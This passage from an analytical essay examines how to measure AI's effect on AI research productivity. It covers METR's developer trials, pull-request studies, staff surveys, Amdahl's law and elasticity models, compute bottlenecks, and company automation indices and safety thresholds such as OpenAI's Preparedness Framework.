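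Jaffe and Sherburn ran a cleaner test. For four of their problems, they hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress, and told the models only that a score existed. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who couldn't see it either.

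If the drop is real, an agent without a score loses about half of its efficiency but can still do useful work. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test and used it to build its own score. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good substitute score is a research skill, and on this evidence newer models are better at it.

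But even when the score is hidden, the agent still has a definite goal. On the Personas question, it also had to decide what result would be worth having, and a substitute score for the wrong goal would only have helped it pursue that goal more efficiently. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. With agents like the ones it tested, people would then have to turn open questions into ones that a program can score, and to check that a high-scoring result still answers the original question.

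## Measuring whether people work faster with AI

An agent's test scores don't show its uplift, meaning how much faster people work with it, because people still have to frame the questions and check the results. Uplift is hard to measure because doing a task once makes it easier the second time. For example, a developer who has fixed a bug with AI already knows the answer, so timing her on the same bug without AI wouldn't give a useful comparison.

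Comparing how long a programmer takes on tasks with and without AI doesn't work if she chooses which ones to give to the AI. Suppose she has ten easy bugs that take an hour each and ten hard ones that take three hours each, and AI makes no difference to either. If she uses AI only on the easy ones, her AI tasks average one hour and the others three, so AI seems to make her three times as fast.

### Letting a coin decide

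A randomised trial takes that choice away from her. She lists her tasks in advance, and a simulated coin toss assigns each one to "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed". Both groups then get a similar mix of easy and hard bugs. With enough tasks, any large difference in average completion time must come from the AI.

Some earlier trials gave everyone the same task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that delivers web pages, as quickly as possible. Those using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 56% faster than those without it. But a basic server is a textbook exercise, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar ones.

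METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used real work instead. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR paid them $150 an hour. On the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

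After adjusting for task difficulty, the developers took 19% longer on the 136 tasks with AI allowed than on the 110 without it. The uncertainty interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial was barely large enough to rule out no effect. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

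The developers were free to ignore the AI on any task, so someone who used it only where it saved time would not have slowed down. Becker and colleagues identify five likely causes of the slowdown, including over-optimism about the AI. The others are that the developers knew their projects too well to need much help, the projects were large (over a million lines of code on average), the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its suggestions were unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44%). Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may justify a small loss of time.

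The models in this trial are long out of date, so its slowdown is no guide to current tools, but the trial still shows how far belief can differ from measurement. The developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, while the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. They misjudged the effect of the AI rather than time in general, since their forecasts of which tasks would take longer were fairly good.

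### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with the reasons not to rely on them.

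The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because a coin flip might mean doing those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

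Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide a real saving. A hypothetical developer has twelve tasks that each take her four hours by hand. AI doesn't help with eight of them but cuts the other four to one hour each, so with AI she needs 36 hours for all twelve instead of 48, a saving of 25%. If she keeps the four quick ones out of the trial, randomisation gives a fair comparison for only the other eight, and the measured saving is zero.

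Other developers refused to take part, and they were probably among those who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. One participant completed none of the tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI. Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and then works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, it is unclear whether the task took her ten minutes or an hour.

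METR (2026) considers the estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. It thinks the speedup was probably larger in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

A trial could stop developers from holding back particular tasks by assigning people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. But even fewer developers would agree to take part. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and a return to fixed tasks. As AI becomes more useful, it costs more to pay people to work without it, so these trials may become harder to run as their results become more important.

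### Counting what developers produce

Observational studies avoid the refusals because they use records of work that people did anyway. They can also follow thousands of people for years. But people decide for themselves when to use AI, so researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

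By April 2026, developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 they opened in early 2025. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the company. The researchers therefore compared each developer's increase after starting to use AI with the increase over the same months among colleagues whose AI use didn't change. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or a factor of 1.25.

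Their main estimate by this method is 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest accumulated over months of use. But developers who get more done may use AI more as a result, which would inflate the estimate. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who haven't started yet, put the average effect of starting at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The data show quite convincingly that output rose with AI use, but they don't establish how much AI raised it.

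A public target also gives people a reason to game it, but developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain, and they produced more features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. Output rose as each developer took up the tools, whereas it should have jumped when the target was new if pressure from management had been the cause.

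The extra code doubled reviewers' workload. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to withdraw didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that figure might miss damage to the code that takes longer to appear. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial used mature projects, so it took place in a setting where AI helps least.

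Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software further along its path to users. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with current non-users would have been unreliable, because many of them may use AI privately. The figures below combine the effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

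| Measure | Output with AI relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Depending on the measure chosen from this table, AI makes developers 17 times as productive or 30% more productive. Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains further down the table to the work people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. Either the additional apps weren't much good or users hadn't found them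 yet.

The two studies' results differ even for pull requests, with a factor of 2.5 on GitHub and 1.46 at the company. This may be partly because less active developers gained more in the GitHub data, while He and colleagues studied professionals who already produced about 21 pull requests a month. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a full-time engineer.

### Asking people how much faster they are

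Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one on a model that it hasn't released. But respondents have to estimate how their month would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial got this kind of estimate wrong.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about the value of their work as well as their speed, because the two can differ widely. For example, a researcher might complete her usual week of experiments and also have an agent build a set of charts that would have taken her two weeks by hand. She has done three weeks' work in one, so her speed has tripled. But if the charts are worth only as much to her team as one extra day of experiments, the value of her work has risen by a factor of 1.2.

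The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. One question asked how long it would have taken to produce the same value without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire instead. On a question about change over time, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the 1.25 that developers in METR's trial believed at the time, when their measured uplift was below 1, meaning they worked more slowly with AI.

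METR itself doubts that the answers are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to respond. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

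Anthropic's staff have reported much larger numbers. The company's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. For Claude Mythos Preview, it polled 130 people on Slack and found an uplift of about 4. The figure was about 6 for Mythos 5. By October 2026 it was around 12 for the best internal model, according to The Indian Express, which describes this as double the previous result.

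In small surveys, a few extreme answers can distort the mean. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic report in which the uplift heavy users reported had a median of 2 but a mean above 3. If 17 people answer 2 and one answers 20, the median is 2 but the mean is 3.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR also considers the October polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons are that staff answered with little effort and that a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

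Misjudging how long tasks take would not by itself explain a figure as high as 12. If Anthropic's staff overstate their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, correcting for this only reduces 12 to 8. A larger error may come from how people interpret the question. METR suspects that respondents in Anthropic's surveys consider the tasks they do now and imagine doing all of them by hand. An engineer who has agents write 30 small tools in a week may be right that writing them by hand would have taken twelve weeks, but without AI she would have written only the two she needed most and moved on to other work.

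METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and put the question to managers or staff who study productivity. Even people with full access to Anthropic's data may not get a precise answer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in response to METR's assessment that AI speeds up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

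### Which designs to trust, and for whom

The table ranks the designs by how well they can show that AI caused a gain, starting with the strongest:

| Design | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | METR's trials | The effect of AI on the time people need for the tasks in the trial | People keep out the tasks on which AI helps most |
| Same workers before and after, compared with colleagues | He and colleagues | Whether output rises with AI use over months of real work | Workers choose when and how much to use AI |
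| AI users matched with similar non-users | Demirer and colleagues | How far extra code leads to finished products | Users and non-users may differ in ways the data don't record |
| Detailed survey | METR's survey | How much people think AI adds to the value of their work | People misjudge how they would do without AI |
| Quick poll | Anthropic's Slack polls | Whether staff find a new model more helpful than the last | Vague question, hasty answers |

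The order assumes that each study goes to plan. METR's second trial didn't, so the estimate of 1.46 from He and colleagues is better evidence about the tools of early 2026 than the trial's savings of 4% or 18%.

All three kinds of study above the surveys measured software development. The gains they measured are a reasonable stand-in for AI researchers' gains when writing code, and may understate them. The code for an optimiser test is new, and the team may never use it again, so it resembles the recent projects at He and colleagues' company more than the decade-old ones in METR's first trial. Staff at frontier companies can also use models that nobody outside has.

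The comparison is much weaker for the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, which pull requests and releases don't record. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024, but as Kwa points out, that doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the work.

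## From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five on work such as designing the experiment and interpreting its results. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half a day and she finishes the project in 5.5 days, about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the other work would still take five days, so faster coding alone can at most double her speed.

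In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the remaining time is 1 − p for the unchanged part plus p/s for the faster part. The speed of the whole rises by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, this gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p). The formula is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share.

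The law is a useful check on large claims. If staff at Anthropic did the same mix of work as before AI, a 12-fold uplift would require that at most about 8% of that work was not sped up by AI. AI would have to speed up nearly everything they do, including meetings and choosing experiments.

The same arithmetic limits the improvements that research produces. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose total computation is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is fast at first, then stalls once the other process makes up nearly all of the computation. Some improvements also have little room to grow. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

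### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but people do more of a task when it becomes faster. A researcher who once spent a week working out which of two designs was better may now have an agent build both instead.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how much people replace one kind of work with another when relative prices change. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work rises by about σ percent. If σ is 0, the mix stays fixed, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, where more of one is of little use without the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, like tea and coffee.

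The usual formula for this is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (β·n^ρ + (1 − β)·m^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here, n is the amount of code and m the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its amount before AI, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If a tool makes coding g times as fast and people divide their time in the best way, their uplift is

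uplift = (β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)).

If the same researcher has β = 0.5, g = 10 and σ = 0.5, her uplift is (0.5 × 10^(−0.5) + 0.5)^(−2) = 2.3. She cuts coding to 24% of her time and spends the hours she saves on other work. If σ = 2, her uplift is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5, and she spends 91% of her time coding, because she now uses code for much of what her other work used to do. At σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula simplifies to g^β.

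| Elasticity | Uplift | Time spent coding | Code written | Highest possible uplift from faster coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 9% | 1.8 times | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 24% | 4.8 times | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% | 18 times | No limit |

When research tasks complement each other, automating only some of them always leaves a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be high. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large number of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. In his model, unlimited AI labour could raise research output up to 5.9-fold if it covered half of the tasks, and up to 366-fold if it covered 90%. Under Amdahl's law, the limits would be 2-fold and 10-fold. His ceilings are higher because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. But the model assumes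 that all researchers are equally good at every task, and a programmer whose job an agent has taken over may not be much help in choosing experiments.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per day for the second quarter of 2026. If each line is worth as much as before, the mix of work must have changed. When coding takes up half of the original working time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code with the same mix of work.

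In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI speeds up nothing else, that a line of code is as valuable as before, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result barely changes with an elasticity of 0.5 (2.75) or 2 (2.91).

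The result is stable because two effects nearly cancel out. If code and other work are complements, coding must become about 23 times as fast before researchers write eight times as much code, and this frees many hours for other work. If they are substitutes, coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast, but researchers then spend 83% of their time on it. The stability is partly luck, because eight is close to 7.4, roughly the factor of increase in code output at which the effects cancel best.

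The share of researchers' time that coding used to take matters much more. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he thinks a more thorough analysis should vary it. With an elasticity of 1, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. The uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of their time. AI probably also speeds up some of their other work. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

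A line of code may also be worth less than before if AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick chart, while people still carefully write or check the code for a large training run. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase than this. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it has more than tripled since.

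Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague and a co-author of the METR trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thought that Kwa relied too heavily on one number. He argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 1, that gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush was also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter whom Anthropic counts as a contributor. The company includes anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, whether or not they do research.

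Commenters on Kwa's post added that much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, which bring in revenue but don't necessarily advance research. One also questioned the assumption that researchers use their time well. Kwa infers that code is valuable to research from how much of it researchers produce, but they may be producing more than research needs because agents make coding easy and the company counts the output.

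Kwa's central estimate after these caveats is about 2.5. Rush's figures are guesses, but Kwa's estimate also depends on a guessed share of time. The eightfold increase is therefore weak evidence that uplift exceeds 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents, and how much of the new code goes into research.

### From researchers to research

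Research also needs compute, and researchers can't turn the hours they save into chips. To convert researcher uplift into faster research, Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

This is how he got from an uplift of 2.83 to a speed-up of 1.77 with compute unchanged. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5. According to the same formula, a company that triples its compute without any uplift speeds up its research by a factor of 1.6.

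The exponents are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's exponent should equal its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third for researchers, an uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

Greenblatt's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 1. The true value makes little difference while uplift is small, but a large difference once uplift is large. Suppose researchers become ten times as productive with the same chips. With the weights still at 0.55 and 0.45, research becomes 4.8 times as fast if the elasticity is 2, and 3.5 times as fast if it is 1. If it is 0.5, research becomes only twice as fast, and no further gain in researcher productivity could make it more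 than 2.2 times as fast. People who expect compute to be the main bottleneck therefore expect a low elasticity.

### Why small tests can miss the best ideas

The elasticity would be low if researchers could judge most ideas only by testing them at close to full scale. In the optimiser example, small tests made the idea look better than it was, but small tests can also make an idea look worse than it is.

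The LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, was a common choice for language models before the transformer, the design behind today's models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds at several small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that an LSTM would need about 350 times as much computation as even an early transformer.

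A better balance between model size and the amount of training text also saves more computation at larger scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Most of the other changes they tested, such as different ways of encoding word positions, each saved less than half of the computation, and about the same share at every model size. The savings also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, cut computation in small models by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

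The 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. But if it is even roughly right, a company that compared the two designs in one small test would have seen a useful improvement without learning how large it would be at scale. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. An automated search based on five-minute training runs would reject such methods.

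### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The two look like substitutes if a company responded by buying far more compute per employee, and like complements if it kept the ratio nearly constant. Across 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that companies can easily replace researchers with compute and vice versa.

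They then replaced the amount of computation with the number of frontier-size experiments it could support. For example, if computation became ten times cheaper while the largest training run grew a hundredfold, a full-size experiment would cost ten times as much. The price of such experiments did rise faster than pay, yet companies didn't replace them with more researchers. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

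Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-size experiments in their data therefore never changes, so the data are little help in showing how companies adjust that number when prices change. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently.

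The assumed ratio also conflicts with a later Epoch AI estimate, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. An error of a constant factor in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

### Ways around the bottleneck

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed and list several ways to reduce the amount of compute needed. The paper has more than twenty authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, but even they say more data are needed to settle the question.

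One way around the compute bottleneck is to run smaller experiments. If researchers could extrapolate reliably from models trained with a thousandth of the frontier compute, the same chips could run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the small experiments still have to grow along with frontier models. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that experiments could stay small while models grew.

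The LSTM results suggest that this is sometimes possible. Gundlach and colleagues used only small models, but they could see the transformer's advantage grow because they compared the two designs at several sizes. But small experiments can mislead. A method that Anthropic's agents found on a small model made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

Researchers can also choose better experiments. The TasteVal results are the most direct evidence from 2026 that judgement can replace experiment compute. Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to having 2.3 times the chips. But the problems were small, and nobody has shown a similar saving on experiments near frontier size.

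Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also reduce the compute needed for the frontier run. If a method halves both and the company then trains a correspondingly larger model, it can run no more frontier-size experiments than before. Compute would limit research less if researchers turned to methods that depend less on it, or found improvements that need no experiments at all.

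Agents and experiments compete for chips, so making inference (running finished models) more efficient could free some chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Suppose agents use 20% of a company's research chips and experiments use the rest. If the agents can do the same work with half as many chips, experiments can use 90% of the chips rather than 80%, a gain of one eighth. Experiments gain nothing if the company uses the freed chips to run more agents.

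### How to find out

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that would measure the elasticity directly. A company would randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to its research teams and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but the company could vary AI labour instead of moving people between teams.

A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the answers would have to be very precise. If researchers and compute have equal weight, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at an elasticity of 1, and by 50% if the two are perfect substitutes. Few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the cases much better, because output would rise to 1.8, 3.2 or 5.5 times its old level,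 but managers would find such a large increase harder to imagine.

Company data could also reveal limits other than compute. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in its October 2026 assessment, but one could appear as agents do more of the work. Chan and colleagues point out that a training run can take three months or more, even if researchers work faster. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training. Data may also run short in some fields. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can check the answers, while in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

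Companies publish little of the data needed to identify these limits, but each should leave signs that outsiders can look for:

| Bottleneck | Expected sign | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and review | Researchers spend more of their time choosing and checking work, and finished results wait for decisions | Companies stop reviewing agents' plans and their results don't get worse |
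| Experiment compute | Planned experiments wait for chips, and models improve faster only when the company adds chips | Companies with few chips keep up with those that have many |
| Inference compute | Companies ration their researchers' use of agents | Agents have spare capacity |
| Data | Models keep improving at mathematics and code but slow down where programs can't check answers | Models improve as fast in fields without automatic checks |
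| Length of training runs | New base models don't arrive any faster, and most gains between them come from post-training | The time between new base models shrinks |

Heavy spending on chips doesn't by itself show that compute is a bottleneck, because a company would also buy more chips if they were a cheap substitute for researchers. A sudden change in one input would be more informative. If a company opened a large data centre, used it for experiments and soon found better methods much faster with the same staff and agents, then a lack of chips had probably been holding it back.

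## Reading the companies' own records and safety thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures on how they use AI in their research. Both also have safety policies that set thresholds, which are levels of AI capability or progress at which they plan stronger precautions. The figures cover frontier research that outside researchers can't study. But the companies choose what to count, and most of the counts measure how much agents do rather than how much this helps research.

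### What OpenAI's records count

OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which summarises the company's data from September 2026. In June, agents were still putting in less effort than people. The measure counts effort whether or not it produces a useful result. If a researcher runs three agents all day on the same bug and only one finds a fix that works, she has used about three agent-workdays on a fix that might have taken her a morning.

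Token spending has the same weakness. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of tokens a day, at OpenAI's prices for outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. If agent-workdays are similarly uneven, a minority of researchers who run many agents at once account for much of the 3.1. The rapid growth is still some evidence that agents are useful, because researchers would probably not keep starting more of them otherwise. But researchers don't pay for the tokens, so they can waste them at no cost to themselves.

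The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of research output. In August, it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with wider use of its agent Codex and with more available compute. Codex, the extra compute, or both may have allowed researchers to run more experiments.

A fall in human work is better evidence of automation than a rise in agent activity. OpenAI's researchers now use human-run support channels less often, partly because agents handle some of the troubleshooting. People are still heavily involved in other work, including high-level planning, and they intervened in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI counts a one-line answer to an agent's question the same as steering the agent away from a hopeless approach, so that figure doesn't measure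 how much of people's time these tasks still take.

In August, OpenAI tightened the rules for using its strongest models, the Astra class, after tests indicated that Astra might have advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's data show that the number of chips allocated to these models fell by about 59% the following week, while the number allocated to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the drop. The restriction seems to have moved research to other models more than it reduced the total amount of research.

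### Shares of research and shares of code

Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of the company's research that AI carries out. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic rates work as AL4 on its scale when Claude leads it and people supervise. AL4 resembles a 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may give other models too much credit. A constant bias can't easily explain the increase, because it would also have inflated February's figure, which was less than 1%. But we can assume the bias was constant only if the same model rated both months by the same instructions.

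The share of tasks led by agents can also rise without people handing over any of their work. Suppose people lead all 100 of a company's research tasks. Agents then become cheap enough to take on 35 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, such as extra charts and repeat analyses. If every task counts equally, agents now lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, and people still lead the same 100. The index would be more informative if Anthropic also reported changes in the number of tasks led by people.

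The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses the index to forecast that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If some of the increase so far comes from new, minor work, extending the trend overstates how quickly people are handing over the research they were already doing.

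Shares of AI-written code are equally easy to misread. According to Anthropic's August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that the company merges into its products and systems. Anthropic had put the share at over 80% for May. Its engineers may still be writing as much code as before, or more, because merged code per contributor has also risen eightfold. If AI's share were exactly 80%, people would be writing a fifth of that eightfold output, or 1.6 times as much code as before. If it were 87.5%, they would be writing as much as before, and AI would be adding seven times that amount.

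Figures like these don't allow a comparison between companies. RAND, a US research organisation, looked at what the industry discloses. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates, the compute used for experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic's index addresses the share of research, but by the company's own definition, and nobody can convert it into OpenAI's agent-workdays. The source of improvements would be the most useful of the three to know, because it bears directly on whether the feedback loop has started. OpenAI has called for AI companies to be legally required to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

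### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets High and Critical thresholds in several categories, including AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in that category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model would reach it by outperforming human research scientists, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

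High, as defined here, is a fairly modest level of assistance. If an extra engineer doubles each researcher's output, the formula Kwa used gives a research speed-up of 2^0.55, or about 1.5 times. A company could therefore reach High well before AI had doubled the speed of its research.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave this rating to GPT-6.2 Astra but not to GPT-6.2 Sol. The system card, which thezvi quotes at length, lists OpenAI's five tests of whether a model could speed up AI research, from debugging failed experiments to building models for machine-learning contests.

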